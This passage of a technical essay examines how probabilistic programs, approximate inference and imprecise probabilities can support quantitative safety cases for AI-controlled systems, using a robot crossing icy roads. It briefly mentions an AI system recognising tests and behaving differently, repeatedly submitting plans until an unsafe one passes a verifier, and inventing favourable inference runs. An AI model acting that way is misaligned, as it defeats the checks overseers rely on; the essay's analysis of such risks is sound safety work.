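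An inaccurate model is a much bigger worry. On a road that is icy twice as often as Program A assumes, the real collision probability is 0.046. Running the program 1.84 million times would still give an interval of about 0.027 to 0.029, and more runs would only narrow it around the wrong number.

Small modelling mistakes have the same effect. In *UPPAAi* (2026), Anthropic's Claude built and checked a model of a system with strict timing limits. Claude predicted that the system would miss a limit with probability 1/64. Simulation with UPPAAL SMC put the probability between 0.027 and 0.038, and an exhaustive check confirmed a value of 2/64, or about 0.031. But three other simulation results were misleading because of mistakes in the version of the model that Claude wrote for simulation. Comparing these results with other checks exposed the mistakes, which the confidence levels could not have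 done.

Testing on real roads removes the need for a simulator, but the results still apply only if future conditions resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make a safety record from earlier years less reliable. They also warn that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. In that case, even if all 3 million runs were safe, the bound would apply only to the system's behaviour during tests.

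## How wrong can approximate inference be without a warning?

Statistical model checking relies on independent runs, and observations can make those runs take far too much computation. Most inference engines therefore use approximate algorithms, which concentrate on traces that explain the data well. These algorithms often give an answer in minutes, but without a margin of error that a verifier could rely on.

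Suppose an engineer has inferred a robot's braking distance from test data. The brakes are good with posterior probability 99%, in which case the distance follows a bell curve centred on 10 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. They are worn with probability 1%, in which case the curve is centred on 20 metres. The robot hits a wall if it needs more than 15 metres to stop, so the collision probability is 0.01. All three main families of approximate algorithms can estimate this probability as almost 0, even when the software works as intended.

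### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo proposes a long series of small random changes to a trace and accepts or rejects each one, as in the Gen example. If the chain can reach every part of the posterior, a theorem guarantees that the fraction of time it spends in an event converges to that event's posterior probability. The theorem does not give the number of steps needed to get close. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues warn in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) that the results of a finite run "can be almost arbitrarily bad".

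Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Stan's default, treats the current values as a ball on a landscape where probable values lie in valleys. At each step, the engine gives the ball a random push, calculates where it rolls, and accepts or rejects the new position to correct for numerical error. This works very well within one valley. But to reach the worn-brake valley, the ball has to get over a ridge of very improbable distances around 15 metres, and only about one push in 1.5 million gives it enough energy.

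An engineer who runs four chains of 1,000 steps, all starting with good brakes, therefore has less than a 0.3% chance of seeing worn brakes. The estimated collision probability will almost certainly be 0. Estimating the true probability of 1% reasonably well would take hundreds of millions of steps.

### Variational inference

Variational inference adjusts a simpler distribution, which Pyro calls the guide, to bring it close to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a guide q and a posterior p, it is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q.

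This method promises less than a Markov chain does. With unlimited computation, the best it can do is find the closest guide of the chosen form, and it may get stuck on a worse one. The engine also can't measure the remaining divergence directly. It calculates a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which satisfies

$$\log Z = \text{ELBO} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Raising the ELBO lowers the divergence, but nobody knows how far it still has to go, because Z is unknown.

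Even a known divergence may say little about safety. Pinsker's inequality limits the error in the probability of any event E:

$$|q(E) - p(E)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}.$$

A divergence of 0.01 allows an error of about 0.07. For example, a guide that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads when the true chance is 57% has a divergence of 0.01. The divergence would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹² to guarantee an error of at most one in a million.

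In the braking example, a guide that matches the good-brake curve and leaves out worn brakes has a divergence of −ln 0.99, also about 0.01. Its estimate of the collision probability is about 0.0000003, but the true value is 0.01. An engineer with a target of one in a million would therefore accept a robot whose collision probability is 10,000 times the target.

Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) prove in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that the mean can be even further off. They construct pairs of distributions whose divergence stays below 0.9 while the error in the mean, measured in posterior standard deviations, can be arbitrarily large. They report that divergences in practice can easily range from 1 to nearly 500.

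### Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo

With unlimited samples, importance sampling converges to the right answer as long as its sampling distribution covers the whole posterior. The good-brake guide covers it, because a bell curve gives every distance some probability.

The rule that the method needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL now measures the divergence of the posterior from the sampling distribution, can be misleading for rare events. It assumes that the logarithms of the weights stay fairly close to their average, but in the braking example they are near 0 for good brakes and around 45 for worn ones. The divergence there is about 0.44, so the rule wrongly suggests that two samples are enough.

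Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for rare events, which uses the posterior conditioned on the event. When the posterior is conditioned on a collision, the divergence is about 50, so reliably estimating the collision probability takes roughly e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, samples. After 10,000 samples, the weights are all almost equal and the estimate is almost certainly 0.

A well-chosen sampling distribution can make rare events cheap instead. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair coin flips is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, far too small for plain simulation. Flipping a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and weighting the results gives this probability to within 10% after about 2,000 samples. (Chatterjee and Diaconis discuss the same example, but their figures of 10⁴⁵ samples without weighting and 10²⁸ with it appear to be miscalculated.)

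Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for importance sampling estimates to converge over a series of increasingly difficult problems. For a failure Y drawn from the true distribution of failures, r(Y) is its density in that distribution divided by its density in the sampling distribution. The estimate divided by the true failure probability converges to 1 if and only if r(Y)/n converges to 0, where n is the number of samples. For plain simulation, r is one divided by the failure probability, so n must grow faster than that.

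Beh and colleagues' theorem closes the gap that Chatterjee and Diaconis had left between sample sizes that are clearly too small and those that are clearly large enough. However, it describes only a limit and doesn't give the error for a particular sample size n. They also find signs that plain simulation may converge faster than the best importance sampling when both converge.

Sequential Monte Carlo processes the observations one at a time. After each one, it copies the partial runs that fit well and drops those that fit badly. Its estimates converge with more runs, but with a fixed number of runs it can permanently lose a hypothesis.

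Suppose 1% of 1,000 runs begin with worn brakes, and the first observation is 20 times less likely with worn brakes than with good ones. After the first round of copying, an average of 0.5 worn-brake runs remain, and about 60% of the time none do. If none remain and the later observations are together 40,000 times more likely with worn brakes, the engine reports a probability of 0 for worn brakes when the true posterior probability is 95%. Copying good-brake runs can't bring the worn-brake hypothesis back unless the engine also changes choices already made in those runs.

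### What the checks can detect

R-hat is probably the most widely used check on Markov chains. It compares several chains that start in different places:

$$\widehat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}\,W + \frac{1}{N}\,B}{W}}.$$

Here N is the number of steps per chain, W is the average variance within a chain, and B is N times the variance of the chains' averages. If these averages differ widely, B is large and R-hat rises well above 1.

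Vehtari and colleagues showed that the traditional R-hat misses some obvious problems. They ran four chains, one with only a third of the variance of the others. In 1,000 repetitions, R-hat stayed well below the traditional threshold of 1.1 every time. Their improved version replaces values with ranks and also compares how far values lie from the median, which exposes the faulty chain. They recommend at least four chains and an R-hat below 1.01.

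Neither version of R-hat can detect a region that no chain has visited. In the braking example, if all four chains stay with good brakes, they agree and R-hat is about 1.00. If one chain had started with worn brakes, the traditional R-hat would be about 4.7 and the engineer would know something was wrong. But pooling the chains would then give worn brakes a probability of 25%, because each chain counts equally no matter how improbable its region is. If each starting point has a 1% chance of being on the worn-brake side, all four chains miss it 96% of the time.

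The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would be as informative as the chain's correlated ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend more than 400, which is enough for a stable error estimate in ordinary statistics but very few for assessing safety. Even 400 independent draws without a collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 0.75%. Importance sampling has its own version, based on how unequal the weights are. In the sequential Monte Carlo example, it would be 991 out of 1,000 after the first observation, just before the engine drops the worn-brake runs.

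Pareto k-hat estimates how heavy the tail of the weights is from the largest ones. A value above 0.7 means that a few enormous weights may dominate the result. Huggins and colleagues found that a low value doesn't mean the guide is accurate. In one regression, k-hat was only 0.34, but the guide missed a strong correlation between two unknowns. Its covariance error was 0.72, while the posterior covariance itself measured 0.93 on the same scale. Weighting the draws reduced the error to 0.11, so the low k-hat had correctly indicated that the weights were reliable.

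Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's average share of the total instead, and accepting the result if this share is below, say, 0.01. They also show that this check can accept a wrong result. In a version of their example with a million possible values, the posterior puts half its probability on one value and spreads the rest evenly over the others. If the sampler chooses values uniformly, 10,000 samples miss the high-probability value 99% of the time. All the weights are then equal, so the largest one's share is 0.0001 and the check passes.

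Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests an engine on artificial data for which the answer is known. It works as follows:

1. Draw the unknowns from the prior.
2. Use them to generate artificial data.
3. Run the engine on those data and find the rank of each true value among the posterior samples.
4. Repeat many times and check that all ranks are equally common.

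This test catches many systematic errors, such as posteriors that are consistently too narrow. However, it measures average performance over the prior, not whether the answer is right for the data the robot has. If worn brakes have a prior probability of 1%, a test with 100 artificial datasets has a 37% chance of including no case of worn brakes. An engine that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes, unless the test includes quantities that depend on both the data and the unknowns.

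Bidirectional Monte Carlo also uses simulated data. The values that generated the data are an exact draw from the posterior, so the engine can start from them and work backwards to the prior. Working forwards gives an estimate of log Z that is unlikely to be much too high, and working backwards gives one that is unlikely to be much too low. In 2016, Roger Grosse, Siddharth Ancha and Daniel Roy used the gap between the two estimates to bound the engine's average KL divergence from the posterior. This bound is much more informative than a pass-or-fail check, but it applies only to simulated data, and an engine with a divergence of 0.01 can still miss the possibility that the brakes are worn.

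### Where a finite run has a proved error

For some programs, it is possible to prove how close a sampler gets after a given number of steps. Suppose a Markov chain for Program A redraws the whole run from the prior at each step. It accepts the new run with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, or 1 if the new weight is higher. Kerrie Mengersen and Richard Tweedie proved in 1996 that if no weight exceeds M, the error in any event's probability after t steps is at most

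$$\left(1 - \frac{Z}{M}\right)^t.$$

The proof can use a coupling, which runs two copies of the chain with shared randomness, one starting from the posterior and the other from any state. At every step, both can move to the same fresh draw from the posterior with probability at least Z/M, and they stay together from then on. For Program A, Z/M is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3, so after 40 steps the error is at most 0.7⁴⁰, which is less than one in a million. A verifier could run many such chains independently and apply Hoeffding's inequality to their final states. For a hundred independent warnings, Z/M is 0.3¹⁰⁰, and the chain would need around 10⁵³ steps.

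Importance sampling has a similar guarantee. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews finite-sample bounds for quantities with known limits, such as probabilities. These bounds guarantee an accurate estimate when the number of samples is much larger than ρ, the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. For Program A, ρ is only 2.4. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives sample sizes below which the method can't be accurate for all quantities of interest. In a realistic model, ρ is unknown, but it can't exceed M/Z, where M is an upper limit on the weights. A verifier could therefore bound ρ using a proved value of M and a guaranteed lower bound on Z, perhaps from GuBPI.

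Stronger results are available for log-concave posteriors, whose log density curves downwards everywhere. Langevin Monte Carlo repeatedly takes a small step, of size h, towards higher density and adds random noise. If two runs use the same noise and the curvature is at least m, each sufficiently small step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − mh. For the good-brake curve alone, m is 1, so with h = 0.01, two runs that start 10 metres apart are less than half a millimetre apart after 1,000 steps. The finite step size makes the standard deviation 0.25% too large, however many steps are taken. Arnak Dalalyan and others have proved similar bounds in many dimensions, where the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the dimension.

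A log-concave posterior can't have two separate peaks, so the full braking example doesn't qualify, and neither will many programs with branches. Pierre Jacob and colleagues have developed more general methods, which estimate how far a chain is from convergence by simulating pairs of chains and measuring how long each pair takes to meet. But if every pair starts with good brakes, the chains in each pair meet quickly and the estimate is too optimistic. The estimate is a sound bound only if someone proves a limit on the meeting times.

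Perfect sampling avoids the problem by producing exact draws from the posterior. The poll's method of discarding runs is one example. In 1996, James Propp and David Wilson found another, called coupling from the past. It runs a chain from every possible starting state, using the same random numbers for all of them, and starts the chains further and further back in time until they all reach the same state by the present. That state is an exact draw, so the usual statistical bounds apply. Most programs have far too many starting states to track, but in some models the states can be ordered so that following only the highest and lowest is enough.

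Huggins and colleagues bound the error of variational inference, assuming only that the guide and the posterior have finite moments, such as a finite variance. They combine the ELBO, which is a lower bound on log Z, with an upper bound called the CUBO. The gap between these bounds limits a divergence between the guide and the posterior, and this divergence limits the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn the guide into the posterior. If this distance is at most ε, the guide's mean and standard deviation are each within ε of the posterior's.

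The bounds can be very loose. In a standard model of a treatment's effects in eight schools, the bound was 15, while the actual errors in the mean and standard deviation were 0.14 and 0.03. For a guide that fitted the regression well, the bound was 0.39 and the actual error 0.01. A small Wasserstein distance doesn't limit the error in a collision probability without further assumptions, because moving probability from 14.99 metres to 15.01 adds very little to the Wasserstein distance but turns safe stops into collisions.

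A bigger problem is that the software estimates the ELBO and the CUBO from samples of the guide. Huggins and colleagues recommend guides with slightly heavier tails than a bell curve. Suppose such a guide fits the good-brake curve but misses worn brakes. The bound on the divergence estimated from its samples would almost certainly be below 0.01, which Huggins and colleagues suggest treating as very small, but the true divergence is about 18. K-hat wouldn't give a warning either, since the largest weights in the sample come from good brakes. The inequality is proved only for the exact ELBO and CUBO, so turning the estimate into a statistical bound would require a proved limit on the weights.

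### Can an asymptotic guarantee support a safety case?

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend sequential Monte Carlo for learning world models because exact Bayesian reasoning is usually intractable. To reduce the risk from using too few samples, they suggest favouring theories that people can inspect.

In August 2024, Dalrymple opened the British programme to asymptotic estimates backed by adversarial training. The programme was also exploring whether the full record of a randomised inference run could serve as a certificate. A checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source and that the recorded steps were valid, which could stop an AI system from inventing a favourable run.

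The reasons for accepting such estimates are partly practical. Approximating a posterior is hard in the worst case, and a sound bound may be too wide to be useful. Adversarial search also makes some failures much easier to find. A search for long braking distances that fit the test data would probably quickly find the worn-brake peak, which an ordinary chain almost never finds.

Only a sound bound can support a proof that the risk is below the cap. A guarantee that the engine eventually converges isn't enough, because it doesn't limit the error after any finite number of steps. An engine that prints 0 for its first 10¹⁰⁰ steps and only then starts to calculate can have the same guarantee. A certified record of its first million steps would prove that it printed 0, but the collision probability could still be anything. Adversarial training makes it more likely that someone notices a danger,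 but it doesn't limit the probability of the dangers it misses.

The problem gets worse if an AI system can keep proposing plans until one passes. Suppose the verifier passes one in every 100 unsafe plans. If the system submits 500 unsafe plans and the verifier's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 99.3%.

The dispute is about whether the chance of error is known, rather than about randomness itself. A statistical bound also comes from samples, but it has a stated chance of error. Dalrymple's proposal covered algorithms with such bounds as well as algorithms with only asymptotic guarantees. A verifier can allow for a known chance of error by requiring more confidence when there will be many plans to check.

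The programme had not settled the question when ARIA dropped its machine-learning strand in November 2025, for unrelated reasons. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann describes certificates as evidence that a system meets its specification. The examples include barrier functions and proofs from automated solvers, but not records of sampling runs.

The reply seems right about accepting a system, but asymptotic methods can still help to reject one. If a sampler finds one trace that ends in a collision, a tool such as GuBPI can examine a box of similar traces and try to prove a lower bound on the risk. If that bound exceeds the cap, the verifier can reject the robot without trusting the sampler, because the bound is valid however the trace was found.

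## How can a program express ignorance as well as chance?

Every method so far assumes the program's numbers are correct. Program A sets the probability of ice to 0.2, but the engineer who typed 0.2 may have known only that the road is icy between 10% and 40% of the time. Some probabilistic languages let the engineer specify that range, and the verifier then has to prove safety for every probability in it.

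### The Ellsberg urn

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or green". If r, g and b are the probabilities they assign to the three colours, the first preference implies r > b. The second implies g + b > r + g, and so b > r, which means no single probability distribution fits both preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), many experiments have found this pattern since Daniel Ellsberg described it in 1961, though some suggest that it is rarer than people usually think.

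The pattern makes sense for someone who knows that red has probability 1/3, but knows only that blue has a probability between 0 and 2/3. This is Knightian uncertainty, because nothing favours one number in the range over another. A credal set represents it as a closed convex set of probability distributions, all of which count as possible. ("Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary.) The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any distribution in the set $\mathcal{P}$ gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

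$$\underline{P}(E) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(E), \qquad \overline{P}(E) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(E) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } E).$$

Someone who judges each bet by its lower probability makes Ellsberg's choices. The lower probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and it is 2/3 for "green or blue" and 1/3 for "red or green".

We could instead put a distribution over the unknown proportion, but for a single draw only its average affects the probabilities. If every proportion is equally likely, blue has probability 1/3, the same as red, and we can no longer tell from the answer which of the two probabilities was known.

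### Program A with an unknown frequency of ice

Let q be the probability of ice in Program A, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. After a warning, the collision probability is

$$P(\text{collide} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.08\,q + 0.001\,(1-q)}{0.8\,q + 0.1\,(1-q)}.$$

This rises steadily with q, so its minimum and maximum are at the two ends of q's range. They are 0.0089/0.17, or about 0.052, and 0.0326/0.38, or about 0.086. Each numerator must be divided by the normalising constant for the same q. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest constant, and the largest numerator by the smallest constant, would give a needlessly wide range of 0.023 to 0.19.

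For a robot that always crosses, the collision probability before any warning is 0.01 + 0.09q, which ranges from 0.019 to 0.046. Part of this range is above the cap of 0.02, so the verifier has to reject the robot. For a robot that waits whenever the sensor warns, the probability is 0.009 + 0.011q, which ranges from about 0.010 to 0.013, so this robot passes. Its risk would rise only to 0.02 even if the road were always icy, so the engineer can certify it without knowing how often the road is icy, as long as the sensor's error rates are right.

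### Choices without probabilities

For human behaviour, even a range of frequencies may be hard to defend. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an interpretable and highly accurate model of humans would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest that the world model instead specify a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier then has to prove safety for every combination of behaviours in these sets.

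Making the set too large is safe, because a proof that covers pedestrians who might step out at any moment also covers pedestrians who never do. But a robot may then have to wait forever for people who would have let it pass. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), which summarises a workshop for the Safeguarded AI programme, lists "imprecise reachability probabilities" as the most critical feature to model. These are ranges for the probability of ever reaching a given state, such as a collision.

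Programs can express such sets through nondeterministic choice, which offers several ways to continue without assigning them probabilities. In McIver and Morgan's language, a proof about such a choice must hold for the worst option, so an upper bound on the crash probability uses the larger of the two values. In a Markov decision process, a scheduler makes the choices. The scheduler represented the AI system's policy when a model checker searched for the most dangerous policy, but it can also represent pedestrians or the weather.

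*noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) adds nondeterministic choice to Dice, a language with exact inference. In the paper's example, a vehicle crosses a runway while a plane approaches. At each step the vehicle moves forward with probability 0.5 or 0.75, but the program doesn't specify which. A sensor reports the vehicle's position correctly 90% of the time and otherwise reports a random position. If its first three readings place the vehicle before the runway, then on it, then past it, the highest probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is about 3.6%. If the program instead used a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.75, the answer would be about 2.2%, which is 40% below the worst case.

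Observations make the worst choice harder to find. Suppose that half of all machines always produce the observed reading and fail with probability 0.75. For the other half, an unknown setting takes one of two values. Under setting A, a machine produces the reading with probability 0.5 and fails with probability 0.5. Under setting B, both probabilities are 0.05. After the reading, the overall failure probability is 0.717 under setting B and 0.667 under setting A, even though machines in the second half fail more often under A. Setting B makes the reading rare in the second half, so a machine that produces it is more likely to belong to the first half, which fails more often.

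A verifier therefore can't find the worst case by analyzing the program one piece at a time. Gürtler and Kaminski instead turn the whole program into a compact Markov decision process and solve that. The program must stay within Dice's limits on loops and numbers.

### When the order of two lines matters

Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to choose one of two gates, and a guard locks one of them. The robot gets stuck if it chooses the locked gate. Here are two ways to write this:

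```
lock = unknown(left, right)      gate = coin(left, right)
gate = coin(left, right)         lock = unknown(left, right)
```

If both choices were ordinary random ones, the order of the lines wouldn't matter, because neither line uses the other's result. But in the standard way of combining nondeterminism with probability, an unknown choice may depend on everything that has already happened. The probability of getting stuck is 1/2 in the version on the left but can be as high as 1 in the version on the right, because there the guard can lock whichever gate the coin picked.

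The right answer depends on whether the guard can see the robot. A guard who is watching could lock the gate in front of it every time, but one who locked up last night could not. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove properties of programs whose adversary can't see the random draws. It models the adversary as a list of choices written before the program starts, so both versions of the gate program give 1/2.

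Even such an adversary can exploit the program's structure. Suppose a program tosses a coin x, reads one extra choice from the list if x is 0, and then reads a choice z. With the list "1, 0", z always equals x. The logic therefore has to track which random values could have affected the position in the list. Chen and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, with help from Claude Code.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, wanted a language where rearranging independent lines never changes the answer. They start with a program that makes an unknown choice x and tosses a fair coin z. If x is true, the result is red. Otherwise it is green or blue, depending on the coin. Some ordinary rules for rearranging code turn this into a different program:

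1. Swap the two lines, so that the coin comes first.
2. Move the unknown choice into each branch of the `if` that checks the coin.
3. Rename the variable in one branch from x to y, which should never matter.
4. Add an unused choice of y to the branch that uses x, and an unused choice of x to the other.
5. Move both choices back to the front.

The program now has two separate unknowns, so its result could be red after heads and blue after tails. This was impossible at the start because one value of x applied to both branches. So if all these rules hold, the language can't distinguish one unknown from two.

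### Naming each source of ignorance

Liell-Cock and Staton fix this by giving each source of ignorance a name. Renaming a variable in step 3 then leaves the source's name unchanged, so both branches still refer to the same unknown.

The meaning of a program becomes a function from settings of its named unknowns to ordinary probability distributions. If A is the set of names and each unknown is true or false, then

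$$[\![P]\!] : \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}^A \to \text{distributions over results}.$$

Once a setting is fixed, only ordinary random choices remain, and their order doesn't matter. Each setting gives one distribution, and the credal set consists of all weighted averages of these distributions. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining programs in this way never gives a larger credal set than the standard method does. They also prove that treating any more programs as equal would either equate programs with different credal sets or break the rules for combining programs.

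Their language IMP (2026) puts this into practice. In the simplified code below, `knight` makes a choice of unknown probability:

```
dependent:                         independent:
z = flip(0.5)                      z = flip(0.5)
if z: y = knight("a1")             if z: y = knight("a1")
      return red if y else green         return red if y else green
else: y = knight("a1")             else: y = knight("a2")
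      return red if y else blue          return red if y else blue
```

The credal set of `dependent` is a line between two distributions, certain red and an even split between green and blue. The credal set of `independent` has two more corners, an even split between red and green and one between red and blue. In the guard example, one name for the lock represents a guard who acted last night, and a separate name for each coin result represents a guard who is watching. If a programmer combines two parts of a program that happen to use the same name, IMP reports an error instead of silently linking them. noDice's choices have no names and may always depend on earlier events, which is the more cautious assumption when the unknown is a person.

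Liell-Cock and Staton also describe a robot that crosses a road in two moves, from the near side to the middle and from there to the far side. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. With two unknowns, there are four extreme cases, two of which give the same result:

| Success probabilities of the two moves | Ends on far side | Ends in middle | Ends on near side |
|---|---|---|---|
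| Both 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| One 0.6 and the other 0.9, in either order | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Both 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The probability that the robot ends in the middle of the road is therefore between 0.18 and 0.48. In a second version, the robot moves forwards with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and if it doesn't, it moves backwards with a probability between 0 and 0.2. Each move now has two unknown probabilities, which gives 16 extreme cases in total. The probability of ending in the middle is then between about 0.29 and 0.5.

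Checking only the extremes is safe when each unknown probability affects one random choice, but it can give a wrong bound when one affects several. Suppose two roads share one unknown frequency of ice, between 0.2 and 0.9. A program that makes a single `knight` choice between 0.2 and 0.9, then uses that number for both roads, gives a probability of at most 0.32 that exactly one road is icy. But a shared frequency of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.5. Giving each road its own name raises the bound to 0.74, which is valid but looser than necessary.

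### Three ways to find the worst case

IMP compiles programs to decision diagrams, as Dice does, and leaves the probabilities of the unknowns open. It can then search for the lowest and highest probability of an event in three ways:

| Method | Result | Passes over the diagram for k unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | True lower and upper probabilities | 2ᵏ |
| Gradient | A bad case, possibly not the worst | A fixed number of small steps |
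| Interval | Bounds that contain the true range but may be too wide | One |

The exact method becomes impractical with many unknowns, since 30 unknowns produce over a billion extreme cases. No method is likely to avoid this in general, because finding the exact bounds is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

The gradient method sets every unknown to 0.5, then repeatedly adjusts them all in the direction that makes the result worse. It can get stuck where no small adjustment makes the result worse, even though a distant setting would. In a test on urns with more colours, it was accurate only up to nine.

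The interval method replaces each unknown probability with the whole range from 0 to 1 and does ordinary arithmetic on ranges. As in GuBPI, the same unknown can take different values in different places. For example, if green scores 10, blue −10 and red 0, the average score in `dependent` is exactly 0 whatever the unknown is, but the interval method gives a range from −5 to 5.

A verifier can start with the two methods that need less computation. The system passes if the interval method's upper bound is below the cap, and it fails if the gradient method finds a case above the cap, because that case is in the credal set. The exact method is necessary only when neither happens.

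Some models have a structure that makes the exact answer easy to compute. The crossing robot is an interval Markov decision process, where each transition probability lies in a known range. If the probabilities can vary within these ranges separately at each step, a model checker can work backwards from the end and pick the worst value in each state. It finds the lowest probability of reaching the far side, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, without listing the four cases. This method fails once the program conditions on data, for the same reason as in the machine example. Suilen (2026) describes a harder version in which the robot can't observe its own state and has to choose a policy for the worst case in the set.

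### Can the intervals become useless?

Small ranges can add up to large ones. If each of 100 steps has a crash risk between 0 and 0.01, the total risk is between 0 and 0.63. Evidence may not narrow a range either. If the probability of ice could be anything from 0 to 1, the range is still 0 to 1 after any number of imperfect warnings, because they cannot change a prior of exactly 0 or 1.

However, this problem mostly disappears if the range excludes 0 and 1. Suppose the probability of ice is between 0.001 and 0.999, and the sensor gives five independent warnings, each eight times as likely on ice as on a dry road. The lower bound on the probability of ice then rises from 0.001 to 0.97. Ignorance may also have no effect on the quantity of interest. Liell-Cock and Staton model the Monty Hall game, in which a host opens one of three doors to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch.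 When the host can open either of two doors, nobody knows which one the host prefers, but switching wins with probability exactly 2/3 whatever the preference. If the interval stays wide, reporting a single number instead would only hide the problem.

Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* defines dilation as the case where every possible result of an observation widens the probability interval for an event. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. The probability that the first toss was heads is 1/2 before the second toss is seen, but could be anything from 0 to 1 afterward, whichever way the second toss landed.

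The same thing could happen to a robot. Suppose a road is icy with probability exactly 1/2, and a warning lamp lights up either when there is ice or when there isn't, depending on its unknown wiring. A robot that always crosses has a collision probability of 0.055, which meets a cap of 0.06. Once the robot sees whether the lamp is on or off, the probability becomes 0.1 under one wiring and 0.01 under the other, so it fails to guarantee the cap in either case. The philosopher Roger White argues that this is incoherent, because anyone who knows in advance that they will end up with the wide interval should have it already.

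Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation can occur only if the credal set includes some distributions in which the event and the observation are positively correlated and others in which they are negatively correlated. If the engineer knows that the lamp has nothing to do with ice, the model should treat the two as independent, and the reading then doesn't change the probability of ice. Otherwise, what the lamp indicates about ice depends on how it is wired. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the robot passes.

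I think that depends on whether the cap applies to the robot's whole policy or to each moment.

An agent that judges decisions one at a time by their worst case may also reject good plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two bets on a coin of unknown bias, adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each has a worst case of −10, so the agent refuses both, although taking both guarantees a gain of 5. A verifier that evaluates the whole plan avoids this mistake.

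Infra-Bayesianism builds this kind of consistency into learning. Liell-Cock and Staton list it among the uses of imprecise probability, alongside the foundations of safe AI. Its developers, in *Infra-Bayesianism*, present it as a way to handle a prior that leaves out the true environment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that it extends each distribution μ in a credal set with a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a plan with payoff f is then

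$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\, b)} \big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big).$$

After an observation, the agent removes the outcomes it has ruled out, but adds to b the value they would have had. For the robot and the lamp, let f be 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a collision. If a lit lamp means ice, the remaining outcomes contribute 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the ruled-out dry road adds 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 to b. If it means a dry road, the two numbers swap. Both wirings give a total of 0.945, which matches the original collision probability of 0.055. The agent then rescales all values, which doesn't change how it ranks its options. The plan that was acceptable before the lamp lit up is still acceptable, but someone standing on the road may care more that the current risk could be 0.1.

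Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. It stores only the extreme points of its set, much as IMP checks only extreme cases. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, and in a test with Knightian uncertainty, this agent had a lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it can't yet use a world model like the road-crossing program.

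Finally, somebody has to choose the set, and they may choose badly. If the road is icy half the time, the range from 0.1 to 0.4 is wrong, and the robot that always crosses has a collision probability of 0.055, above the maximum of 0.046 calculated from that range. A range is still easier to defend than a single number, and an engineer who is unsure can widen it. The verifier can also work backwards from the cap. The always-crossing robot meets the cap of 0.02 as long as q is at most 1/9, so an auditor only has to judge whether the road is icy less than about 11% of the time. But widening the range for q doesn't help if the mistake is elsewhere, for example if the sensor detects only half of all ice instead of 80%. The robot that waits after a warning would then have a collision probability of up to 0.0254 for q between 0.1 and 0.4, despite the proof that it stays below 0.02.

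## What happens to the guarantees when part of the program is a neural network?

An engineer who doesn't know how often a road is icy can give a range, but one with a camera and thousands of labelled photographs has another option. The engineer can train a neural network to estimate the probability of ice from a picture, then use its output instead of the 0.2 in Program A:

```
ice = flip(network(image))
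```

A probabilistic program that calls a neural network still defines a distribution. But the network may have a million learned parameters, and no auditor can check them one at a time. How much this weakens a safety proof depends on what the network does in the program.

### Four jobs for a network

| The network's job | Example | What a proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Set probabilities inside the world model | `flip(network(image))` | The output for every input the program can supply |
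| Propose traces to the inference engine | The network in Etalumis | Nothing about the network, if the engine corrects for its proposals and every possible trace can still come up |
| Control the robot | A neural driving policy | The action in every state the robot can reach |
| Act as a distribution over text | A language model that predicts a person's reply | The probabilities of every reply to every prompt that can arise |

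Simulation treats any network as a black box, so the difficulties below affect only exact answers and guaranteed bounds.

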